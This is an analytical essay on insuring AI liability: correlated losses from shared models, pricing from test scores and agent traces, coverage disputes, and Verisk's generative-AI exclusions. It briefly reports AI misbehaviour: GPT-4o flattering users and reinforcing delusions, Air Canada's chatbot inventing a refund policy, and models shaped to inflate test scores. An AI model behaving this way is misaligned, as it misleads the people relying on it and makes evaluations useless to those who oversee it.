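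When the harm rate is known, pooling 100 policyholders cuts the capital needed for each from $4.5 million to about $0.4 million. When the policyholders share one rate and v is 100 percent, pooling cuts it only from $22.5 million to $21.5 million.

To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate how many answers will be harmful, but it doesn't need to predict which ones, just as a fire insurer doesn't need to predict which houses will burn. If its policyholders use the same model, that estimate can be too high or too low for all of them at once.

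### Shared models and shared courts

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80 percent of deployments by businesses that build on large models depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Suppose 80 of the insurer's 100 policyholders divide evenly among three models and the other 20 each use a different one. If v is 100 percent for every model and the errors are independent, the relative variation of the total is about 47 percent, and adding more policyholders in the same proportions barely reduces it. The errors may not be independent, since a new way to get past safeguards can work on several companies' models.

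Trout and colleagues mention two things that limit the damage. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. The backup helps in an outage but does little to prevent harmful answers, because a service that leaves out a drug warning appears to be working normally, so nothing triggers the switch.

The rate can also rise suddenly. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modeling company CyberCube, lists a flawed model version used by many deployers as one way a single fault can reach thousands of organizations.

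Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for such a shock. In most years policyholders have ordinary losses, but with probability q they all have a bad year together. As the number of policyholders grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a bad year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a faulty update triples every policyholder's harm rate for the whole year. Each policyholder's expected loss rises from $5 million to $5.5 million, which the insurer can easily add to the price. But the standard deviation of the average loss per policyholder stays at about $2.2 million no matter how many policies the insurer sells. If the insurer covers 100 policyholders, a bad year costs it $1.5 billion instead of $500 million.

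Nobody knows what value of q to use. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) points out that there is no loss history for estimating how strongly extreme AI losses move together, which leaves only analogies such as cloud outages. A November 2025 outage at a major technology provider cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. But an outage is a weak analogy for a higher harm rate, because everyone notices an outage within minutes, while extra injuries accumulate slowly and may go unexplained for months.

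*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* treats losses from false outputs as often independent from one deployment to the next, and therefore insurable, but finds that they stop being independent when deployments rely on the same few models. It adds that a bad model update, unlike a hurricane, has no outside trigger or measurable strength. No buyer would plausibly pay a premium high enough to cover the worst shared loss.

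Courts are another shared cause of losses. Trout and colleagues observe that one appeals ruling can raise the expected losses of many otherwise unrelated policyholders. Suppose an insurer thinks it equally likely that courts will make developers pay for all ten injuries or for none. The expected number of claims is five, but the actual average will be either zero or ten. This legal uncertainty alone makes v 100 percent. Testing the model cannot reduce it, and spreading policies across different models cannot either unless the policyholders are also spread across different legal systems.

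Insurers may introduce another source of correlation by using AI to assess risks. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that buying tools from several vendors does not diversify away an error in a large model that all the tools share.

Private insurers may be unable to cover the largest shared losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for such losses.

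### Claims with no stable average

So far every claim has cost $500,000. Real claims vary, and in some lines of insurance a few enormous ones make up much of the total. Actuaries often describe such a *heavy-tailed* distribution with a power law. If the smallest claim costs $100,000, a simple version is

probability that a claim exceeds x = (x ÷ $100,000)^(−1/ξ)

The Greek letter ξ (xi) is the *extreme value index*, and a higher value means a heavier tail. The average claim is $100,000 ÷ (1 − ξ), provided that ξ is below 1. At an index of 0.8, the average is $500,000, as in the example, and claims above a given size are about 18 times as common as claims above ten times that size. At an index of 1, they are only ten times as common, so every tenfold range of claim sizes adds the same amount to the average. Claims between $1 million and $10 million, for example, add as much as claims between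 $100,000 and $1 million. The sum grows without limit, so there is no finite average to charge for.

Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) give marine liability as a real example in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*. Estimates of the index for a set of large claims range from 0.8 to 1.1. The variance is infinite throughout that range, and it is doubtful whether the average exists. They conclude that simple insurance coverage is not possible for such losses. Reinsurers typically take on the tail for a negotiated premium.

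Pricing is almost as hard when the index is slightly below 1. At 0.8, half of all claims cost less than about $175,000, but claims above $10 million account for nearly a third of the expected loss. With ten claims a year, one that large occurs about once in 32 years. An insurer with a decade of records has probably never seen one and would set its premium too low. If it estimates the index at 0.8 and the true value is 0.9, the average claim is $1 million, twice what it expected.

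A limit on each claim makes the problem much smaller. With a limit, the expected payment is always finite:

| Extreme value index | Average claim without a limit | Average payment with a $10 million limit per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $500,000 | $374,000 |
| 0.9 | $1 million | $460,000 |
| 1.0 | infinite | $561,000 |
| 1.1 | infinite | $672,000 |

Over the range found in the marine data, the insurer's uncertainty shrinks to less than a factor of two. The developer bears any losses above the policy limit, or the victims do if the developer cannot pay.

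Injuries to one person at a time probably have a lighter tail than marine liability, because even a very large award for one person is small compared with the loss of a loaded ship. Heavier tails are more likely where an AI agent can move money or change other companies' systems. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst incidents are getting worse. They contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 suit over Google's AI search. In that suit, a solar company says false statements cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By their index, incidents per unit of use fell about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. If both trends are real, insurers will see fewer claims for a given amount of use, and the average claim will be harder to estimate.

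### Test scores in place of claims data

Insurers usually set claim frequency from years of past claims. AI systems change too fast for this, so Trout and colleagues propose testing the system and using the scores as if they were claims data. Their formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The probability comes from *performance evaluations*, which run the system on realistic tasks. The system factor adjusts for safeguards and design. The sector factor adjusts for the industry where the system is used, since an error in financial services usually costs more than one in managing inventory. The accumulation loading covers correlated losses. The report does not give values for these factors, so an insurer would have to set them.

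Unlike claims data, test scores describe the current version of a particular system. A deployer with good filters therefore does not pay the average premium for everyone using the same model. Insurers already give discounts for measured safety. Trout and colleagues cite differences of up to about 40 percent in nuclear premiums after engineering inspections, and discounts of up to 25 percent for companies with excellent cybersecurity.

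More testing of the medical assistant would lower v, the relative uncertainty of its estimated harm rate, which is about 1/√k when the estimate is based on k harmful answers. A test of three million answers would find about three harmful ones, for a v of 58 percent, while a test of a billion would find about 1,000, for a v of 3 percent. At a tenth of a cent each, a billion answers cost $1 million, or $10,000 per policyholder if 100 policyholders share the model. The lower v would save each of them about $2 million a year in capital costs.

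Savings that large suggest that something other than the price of generating answers keeps v high. A larger test does not correct grading errors, make unrealistic questions realistic, or measure how many harmful answers lead to injuries.

Developers may also train models to score well on the tests. According to Insurance Business, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that AI models are increasingly shaped by the tests used to evaluate them, which inflates their scores and makes those scores a worse guide to reliability. An insurer can protect itself by keeping its test questions secret or by sampling real traffic.

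To estimate the largest possible claims, Trout and colleagues recommend *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system cause as much harm as it can. They say this puts an upper bound on severity, which is optimistic. Even if the testers fail to extract customer records, someone else might succeed.

### Pricing an agent one task at a time

Xu and colleagues argue that two companies using the same model can have very different risks. An agent that deletes a file may do no harm in a test environment but a great deal in a bank. Their method, *trace-economic underwriting*, prices each task based on the customer, the type of work and the *trace*, the record of the steps the agent took.

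Software first sorts the agent's steps into types such as reading, writing, sending messages and deleting. It then scores each step on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be blamed on it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so a step that only reads data adds no risk. Fixed rules combine the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to give an expected claim:

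expected claim = p × a × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the probability of a claim, a measures how far the loss can be blamed on the agent, and ρ is the share that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. The premium is

(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5 percent of cases

where the insurer chooses θ and λ. For a task with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 claim, the expected claim is $1,000, but the average over the worst 5 percent of cases is $20,000. The choice of λ therefore matters a great deal.

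Tests of trace-based pricing used 25,000 simulated tasks, spread over four types of customer, and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a flat price for every customer of a product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task, while a price based on the trace differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

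The $569 is less impressive than it looks because the test used no insurer's claims data. The "true" losses came from the same kind of rules that set the price, with dollar amounts based on public incidents, so a price that uses the trace was bound to come close. In a more informative check on 5,000 real coding runs, the trace score ranked a dangerous run above a safe one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this does not confirm the dollar amounts. They describe their results as evidence for comparing policies, not as final rates.

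Two other results depend less on the exact amounts. First, accurate prices alone did not reduce losses, but stopping risky tasks for review did. On the real coding traces, stopping them cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. It required reviewing 19 percent of tasks, compared with 51 percent for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection. Second, accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. With a tail loading of λ = 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 24 percent of cases. Raising λ to 1 increased this to about 80 percent, but fewer customers bought insurance.

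The method requires a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, so that past traces are comparable with future ones. Xu and colleagues do not think it can price an unrestricted general-purpose agent. The medical assistant has a defined role, but its trace contains only a question and an answer, not the injury that happens later. The price would still depend on the customer's situation, because a pharmacist would probably notice a missing warning that the man with the two medicines did not.

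Human review may also become less effective as agents act faster. The insurance broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could require different underwriting and pricing for this reason, as Snape (2026) reports in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*.

### Limits, caps and what counts as one loss

Insurers can cap what they pay for each claim, for each policy in a year, and for all policies that depend on one model. The first cap limits losses from heavy-tailed claim sizes, and the other two limit losses from not knowing the harm rate.

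The developer's policy in the first section has a deductible of $1 million a year and an annual limit of $10 million above that. If the harm rate is known, the insurer expects to pay $4 million a year. If v is 100 percent, it expects to pay about $3.5 million, because it keeps part of the savings in good years, while the extra losses in bad years mostly fall above the limit. Losses then use up the limit in about one year in eight. With an annual limit, uncertainty about the harm rate can therefore lower the insurer's expected payments and raise the developer's expected uninsured losses.

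The limit on each policy does not protect the insurer from many policies paying out together. If 100 policyholders use the same model, the insurer could owe $10 million to each, or $1 billion in one year. An insurer willing to risk only $200 million on one model would have to stop after 20 such policies or buy reinsurance for the rest. To enforce that $200 million cap, it needs to know which model each policyholder uses and for what. Laux and colleagues explain that scanning a company from outside can show that it uses Claude, but cannot easily show what for.

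Current policies mostly rely on limits in the tens of millions of dollars and on exclusions for failures at the big model providers. Trout and colleagues call these limits and exclusions blunt but effective. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Munich Re's aiSure, which has backed AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018, charges by volume, limits each guarantee and requires regular reports. The reports could reveal a cluster of failures early.

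Policies also need to define what counts as one loss. *Aggregation clauses* combine claims that share a cause, and their wording can determine who pays. If a policy pays up to $1 million per loss, the insurer pays all $5 million when the assistant's ten injuries count as ten losses, but only $1 million when they count as one. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

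Sampled outputs make this question harder because every harmful answer comes from the same weights. An insurer could argue that all the harmful answers share a cause, even though they were sampled independently and the injured people have nothing else in common. Its argument would be stronger if a faulty update had tripled the harm rate. Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying factor in the contract, for instance by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss. For the medical assistant, a sensible clause might treat injuries as separate unless they result from the same identifiable fault.

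### Repricing after a model update

One advantage of a shared harm rate is that insurers can estimate it from pooled claims. If 100 policyholders using the same model made 1,000 claims in a year, the insurer could estimate the model's rate to within about 3 percent and correct its premiums. But liability claims can take years to settle, sometimes decades, so the developer will have replaced the model by the time the insurer knows the rate. Albrecher and Beirlant list late reports and open cases among the main gaps in insurers' data.

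Testing after each update detects a change in the harm rate sooner than counting injuries does. If an update triples the assistant's harm rate, injuries rise from less than one a month to two or three, which an insurer might not notice for some time. A test of three million answers would usually catch the change. An insurer that charges by use could then set a new price per answer for the new version without rewriting the policy, as long as the developer reports which version gave which answers.

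Raising the premium as soon as the harm rate rises would partly defeat the purpose of insurance, because a developer buys a policy partly in case the next version turns out worse than expected. If the premium triples when the rate does, the developer bears that risk itself and is insured only against chance variation in the number of harms. A compromise would be to fix the premium for a year as long as test results stay within a stated range. The developer would have to report any worse results before release, and the insurer could then charge more or decline to cover the new version.

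### When safer developers decline to buy

Developers know more about their systems than insurers do, which can cause *adverse selection*, a tendency for the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance. Suppose half of all developers have a harm rate of one in a million and the other half have a rate of three in a million, with expected losses of $5 million for each safer developer and $15 million for each riskier one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge every developer $10 million before loadings. If the safer developers find this too expensive and leave, the insurer has to charge the rest $15 million.

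In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, low-risk customers left when all customers were charged the same price. Financial customers then made up a growing share of the pool, and the price rose toward the cost of covering them. Trout and colleagues expect the same problem in the real market, because two systems that look similar can differ greatly in their filters and human oversight.

Even an imprecise test helps a lot. In three million answers, the safer assistants would give about three harmful ones and the riskier assistants about nine. If the insurer offered the lower price to developers whose assistants gave five or fewer harmful answers, it would classify about nine in ten developers of each kind correctly. The insurer does not need to require the test, because safer developers gain by taking it. Once most of them have shared their results, an insurer can reasonably assume that a developer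 that refuses is one of the riskier ones.

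## What insurance policies cover and exclude

A developer's policy may not cover the injury to the man with the two medicines, even if the developer paid a fair premium. Most American businesses buy *commercial general liability* insurance, which pays for accidental injuries to outsiders. Many insurers use standard wording from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Coverage A of the standard policy is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Some companies insure injuries from their products under a separate form.

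The man suffered a bodily injury if the medicines physically harmed him, but the lawyer who lost a fee over invented quotations did not. Coverage A also requires an *occurrence*, which the standard form defines as an accident, including repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions. A separate exclusion removes coverage for injuries that the policyholder "expected or intended". Nobody at the developer intended the answer the man received, but the developer's insurer could still argue that the answer was not an accident.

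### Why Meta's insurers need not defend it

In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that Hartford, Chubb and other insurers need not pay for Meta's defense in lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed children. Individuals had filed about 3,400 complaints, and school districts and local governments about 1,700. Forty-three states had also sued.

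An insurer's duty to defend is normally broader than its duty to pay damages. Under California law, which governed Meta's policies, an insurer must defend if the complaint or other facts it knows suggest even a possibility of cover, but Rennie found no such possibility.

In California, a deliberate act counts as an accident only if some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" produced the damage. Rennie first considered whether the complaints against Meta alleged anything except deliberate conduct. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to keep children engaged. Many complaints also alleged negligence, but Rennie looked at the conduct they described instead of the legal label. It did not matter whether Meta meant to hurt anyone. In an earlier case, a homeowner had hired contractors to cut down trees on land she wrongly believed was hers. The court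 found no accident, though the result might have been different if a contractor had dropped a chainsaw. Rennie found no comparable unforeseen event, such as a dropped chainsaw or a misprint in an advertisement, in the complaints against Meta.

Rennie then considered whether something unforeseen had come between Meta's decisions and the injuries. Meta pointed to harmful posts by its users. Rennie answered that Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver such posts, so their effects were not due to chance. He relied on an opioid distributor's case in which a federal appeals court had called the acts of doctors, pharmacists and users "functionally inevitable".

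In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases. Meta argued that the verdict proved its conduct could have been accidental. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC’s Motion for Reargument* (2026), Rennie disagreed because a company can be negligent without causing an "accident" in the insurance sense. He also entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal. On June 11, Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

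Other judges may rule differently. Google has won the right to argue a similar dispute in a California state court instead of before Rennie (Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*). Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the Meta ruling "potentially troubling" for policyholders. The ruling does not formally decide whether the insurers must pay damages, but an insurer that owes no defense will rarely owe damages.

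### Pleading a claim out of coverage

Design claims help plaintiffs get around Section 230 and the argument that words are not products. In *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, Recamara (2026) points out that these claims also give insurers grounds to refuse cover, because the claims describe harm as the foreseeable result of a deliberate business decision. Insurers could make the same argument about the ChatGPT complaints in California, which challenge features that OpenAI chose to build.

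The man faces the same difficulty. If he says that the developer left out a drug-interaction check to save money, its insurer can reply that this was a business decision. If he says that the assistant malfunctioned, his claim sounds much more like an accident. In *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, the law firm Fenwick calls this "classification risk", meaning that cover can depend more on how the claimant describes the case than on the technology involved. A rich developer can pay him without insurance, but a small one may not be able to.

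### Is a random answer an accident?

The insurer's best argument is that the developer deliberately released a model it knew would give about 100 harmful answers a year. Rennie cited a California case in which a builder laid carpet tiles over a floor despite knowing that moisture might damage them. The court found no accident, even though the builder had underestimated the risk. A developer that has measured its harm rate knows its risk much better than that builder did.

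The developer can answer that Meta designed its features to hold children's attention, and that the features allegedly hurt children by doing so. Leaving out a drug warning did not serve any purpose the developer had. It was more like a misprint, and the complaints against Meta did not allege that kind of error. Rennie wrote that unintended harm alone is no longer enough to make an event an accident in California, so the developer would have to argue that the random draw that left out the warning was itself the unforeseen event.

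Whether the harm was unforeseen depends on whether the court considers only the answer the man received or a year of answers. His answer had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, but at least one harmful answer a year was practically certain. Considering the single answer seems better. A company with thousands of trucks knows that some will crash every year, and it buys liability insurance for that reason. If near-certainty over a year ruled out cover, a developer giving 10,000 answers a year could insure against a harmful one, but a developer giving 100 million with the same model could not.

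Meta cited an asbestos case that supports this view. In it, a California appeals court distinguished between knowing that a product might cause harm and knowing that harm was practically certain. A measured rate of one in a million should not by itself make the man's injury "expected". The developer's position would be much worse if another user had already reported the missing warning for the same two medicines and the engineers had done nothing. No court seems to have decided the question for a generative model.

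### One occurrence or ten

Counting several injuries as one loss can reduce what a policy pays, but it can also increase it, because policies often apply a deductible to each occurrence as well as a limit. Suppose the assistant's ten injuries cost $500,000 each, and the annual limit is too high to matter:

| Terms for each occurrence | Insurer pays for ten occurrences | Insurer pays for one occurrence |
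|---|---|---|
| $100,000 deductible, $1 million limit | $4 million | $1 million |
| $500,000 deductible, $10 million limit | Nothing | $4.5 million |

A developer with the first policy wants the harms counted as ten occurrences, while a developer with the second wants them counted as one. In each case, the insurer will argue the opposite.

Most American courts count occurrences by cause instead of by injury, but they disagree about which cause to count. In *Maurice Pincoffs Co. v. St. Paul Fire & Marine* (1971), an importer had sold contaminated birdseed to eight dealers, and many birds died. A federal appeals court counted each of the eight sales as an occurrence. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), GE wanted to combine thousands of asbestos claims into one occurrence to reach the policies above its first layer of insurance. New York's highest court counted each person's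 exposure separately.

If supplying a harmful answer is like selling a bag of bad seed, the ten injuries caused by the assistant are ten occurrences. This count fits well with answers being sampled independently. But some policies have a *batch clause*, which counts injuries from the same defect in one lot of products as one occurrence. An insurer could argue that all the answers from one version of a model belong to one lot.

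A developer that argues for a single occurrence by saying that one design decision caused all ten injuries comes close to the argument that lost Meta its defense. Treating each answer as a separate accident is safer, but under the second policy the developer would then pay the whole $5 million.

### Verisk's three endorsements

An insurer can avoid most of these arguments by excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk has offered three optional *endorsements*, which are additions that change a policy's terms. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes what each one removes:

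| Endorsement | Policy form | Cover removed for generative AI | Effect on the man's claim | Effect on a defamation claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | No effect | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage | Excluded | None, because this form does not cover defamation |

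Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can produce new material, such as text, images or code. The medical assistant clearly fits this definition, even with its temperature set to zero.

The exclusions apply to injuries "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase to require only a loose causal connection, though they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. Suppose a restaurant uses a chatbot to draft its allergen menu, an employee checks the draft, and both miss the peanuts in a sauce. A general liability policy would ordinarily cover a customer's allergic reaction to the sauce, but the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use of an AI tool, including another company's tool, may be enough for the exclusion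 to apply.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. It removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". A company might therefore lose its cover because a plaintiff alleges that it used AI, even if no AI was involved. The exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

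It is unclear how many policies now contain AI exclusions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026. It also cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. But an insurer with an approved exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

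George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. Testudo sells policies to fill the gap the exclusions leave, which gave him a commercial reason to expect wide adoption. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told the trade magazine Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects rapid adoption, but says insurers may hesitate because broad exclusions make their policies harder to sell. She said that courts had not yet decided a leading case on how to interpret the exclusions.

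### Silent coverage and the gaps between policies

Many policies neither mention nor exclude AI. When the ordinary terms of such a policy cover a loss caused by AI, this is called *silent coverage*. Lathrop GPM suggests that insurers' rush to add AI exclusions supports policyholders who claim this coverage, since insurers would have less need to exclude losses that their policies never covered. Insurers can reply that they may add an exclusion only to prevent disputes. Either way, the man's developer would prefer an old policy that doesn't mention AI to a new one with the CG 40 47 exclusion.

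After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused large losses under policies not written with cyberattacks in mind, the Lloyd's insurance market required its members to state whether their policies covered such losses. AI insurance is also moving toward explicit terms. CSIS reports that in February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said general liability insurers did not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". These insurers may have to pay AI claims for which they collected no premium.

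A buyer can also lose cover without a conspicuous AI exclusion. Fenwick says some insurers are narrowing definitions or rewriting their basic forms, which a buyer may not notice until it makes a claim. The remaining policies may also leave gaps between them. A technology company usually has *technology errors and omissions* insurance for customers' losses from faulty software, but these policies often exclude bodily injury. If its general liability policy excludes generative AI, the company may have no cover for the harm to the man under either policy.

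### What specialist policies offer

Some insurers now sell policies that cover AI expressly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists their launch dates and some of their limits, and Big I describes Testudo's terms:

| Product | What it covers | Limit, where public |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure, since 2018 | Failure to reach a level of performance that the developer guaranteed to customers | |
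| Armilla, since April 2025 | Liability for AI errors, including false outputs | $25 million |
| AIUC, announced July 2025 | Liability for failures of AI agents; linked to an audit | $50 million |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | Physical injury, property damage and financial loss from generative AI, as well as defamation, infringement and data disclosure | |
| Coalition's deepfake endorsement, since December 2025 | Costs of responding to a deepfake | |
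| HSB, since March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses | |

A specialist policy may still not suit the medical assistant's developer. Testudo's policy covers injuries from relying on an AI output, as in the man's case. But Testudo planned to insure companies that use other companies' AI, not developers that sell it or businesses that modify a model to build their own system. It said developers already had technology errors and omissions insurance, but that insurance may be little help with a physical injury. A hospital that offered the assistant to patients could buy Testudo's cover more easily than the developer could.

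Munich Re's product instead covers the compensation a developer owes a customer when its AI performs worse than guaranteed. Suppose a developer guarantees a hospital no more than two harmful answers per million and promises compensation if tests find a higher rate. At the expected rate of one per million, the insurance pays nothing, even if ten people are injured. If a faulty update triples the rate and tests detect the increase, the insurance covers the compensation promised to the hospital. Compensation for the injured patients would still have to come from a liability policy or the developer's own money.

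The coverage limits available to the largest developers are small relative to the claims they face. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while facing claims worth billions. The medical assistant's expected loss of $5 million is well within the limit of a $25 million policy, if an insurer will sell the developer such a policy on suitable terms.

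### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* tries to map the whole market. Its researchers compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, ordinary types of policy and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each one from public material, with AI helping to find sources and check consistency. They found a public position for only 461 combinations, about a third:

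| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

Coverage for false outputs is relatively common, with eight products expressly including it. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it, even if they had not seen the contract, and they call the resulting 52.7 percent an upper bound. That figure does not measure the chance that an insurer will pay a claim. The count also gives a small specialist product the same weight as an endorsement that any American insurer can add to its standard policies.

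The researchers counted Verisk's general liability endorsements as excluding only three threats, though they say a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. If the endorsements excluded all 55 threats, the share of expressly covered combinations could fall to about 47 percent.

A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, shows much less cover. It compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of corporate insurance and marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. This is compatible with *The Insurability Frontier* because most of the express cover in that paper comes from specialist products. The table, published in October 2025, did show cover for physical injuries from defective AI under general and product liability policies, but insurers can now use CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 to remove that cover.

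*The Insurability Frontier* found no product that covers an insurer's accumulated losses when one widely used model fails. The researchers consider this the only new insurability problem among the 55 threats they examined. They compare companies' false claims about their own AI to other deliberate deception, which liability insurance has long excluded. For agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out, they recommend changing the design before buying insurance.

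### Why insurers exclude AI, and the case against it

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious, because correlated losses from shared models could exceed what they can pay, and they often do not know which models their customers use. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, most answers reflected opinion rather than data. Past losses are also a poor guide to the cost of a typical claim. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

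Lam argues that exclusions keep other insurance available, because an underwriter who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure a business at all. A restaurant whose policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, for example, is still covered if a customer slips on a wet floor. The argument is reasonable for a narrow exclusion but less convincing for one that removes cover whenever a plaintiff merely alleges that someone used AI.

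CSIS argues that exclusions could slow AI adoption, since many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. It accuses insurers of regulating "by withdrawal" instead of offering cover to companies that meet safety standards. To help insurers price the risk, it recommends a federal database of AI incidents and licensed organizations that could check companies' safeguards. It also wants state and federal officials to work together before the current exclusions become standard.

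Its main historical example is the Western sanctions that cut Iran's oil exports in 2012, partly by denying tankers the insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. Denying insurance would restrict AI less, because most businesses can use a chatbot without showing anyone a policy, although some customers demand proof of insurance from their suppliers. Verisk's endorsements have been available for less than a year, so there has been little time to measure their effect on adoption.

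The worry is most persuasive for small deployers. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and that other large developers offer comparable terms. The developers' promises to cover copyright claims do not extend to physical injuries. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for the medical assistant under such terms, and a court orders it to pay an injured patient $500,000. The clinic can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. If its own liability policy contains CG 40 47, it must pay at least $440,000 itself.

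## How the liability rule affects a developer's spending on safety

A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and the strength of that reason depends on when the law makes it pay. The standard economic model, from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver chooses how carefully to drive and how many miles to cover. Likewise, a developer chooses how much to spend on making each answer safe and how many answers to give.

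### Care and volume

Let N be the number of answers a year, and x the developer's spending on care for each answer. The probability that an answer injures someone is p(x), which falls as x rises, and h is the average cost of an injury. Care and injuries together cost

N × (x + p(x) × h)

For a given number of answers, the socially best level of care minimizes this total. That usually means accepting some injuries, because at some point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm. An extra answer is worth giving if its value exceeds the cost of producing it plus x + p(x) × h.

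Without a filter, the medical assistant's expected harm is five cents an answer. The filter from the earlier example costs $2 million a year, or two cents an answer, and reduces the expected harm to two cents, so the total of harm and filter cost falls from five cents to four.

The developer's own costs depend on the liability rule. Negligence and the risk-utility test have the same effect here, because under both the developer pays damages only if it should have used the filter. Both are listed in the table as "fault-based". The table's figures are calculated on the assumption that everyone with a valid claim wins it.

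| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the filter | Developer's yearly cost with the filter | Developer's choice | Loss left with the injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million | Buys the filter | Nothing |
| Fault-based rule | $5 million | $2 million | Buys the filter | $2 million |
| No liability | Nothing | $2 million | Does without it | $5 million |

The developer takes the same level of care under strict liability as under the fault-based rule, but pays twice as much under strict liability. Geistfeld's "perfection tax" does not arise here, because under strict liability a developer without a filter also pays for every injury.

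Under strict liability, a court only has to determine how much harm the assistant did, while under a fault-based rule it also has to determine how much care was worth taking and how much the developer took. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, points out that a court's standard of care cannot include precautions the court is unable to observe, so only strict liability gives a company a proper incentive to take them. This could matter a great deal for language models, because anyone can see whether an assistant has a filter, but an outsider can hardly judge thousands of small decisions about training data.

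### Twice as many answers

If the assistant's traffic doubles and the filter's cost doubles with it, the developer's yearly cost under strict liability rises from $4 million to $8 million. Under the fault-based rule it rises from $2 million to $4 million, all of it for the filter. Injured people bear the remaining losses, which rise from $2 million across four people to $4 million across eight.

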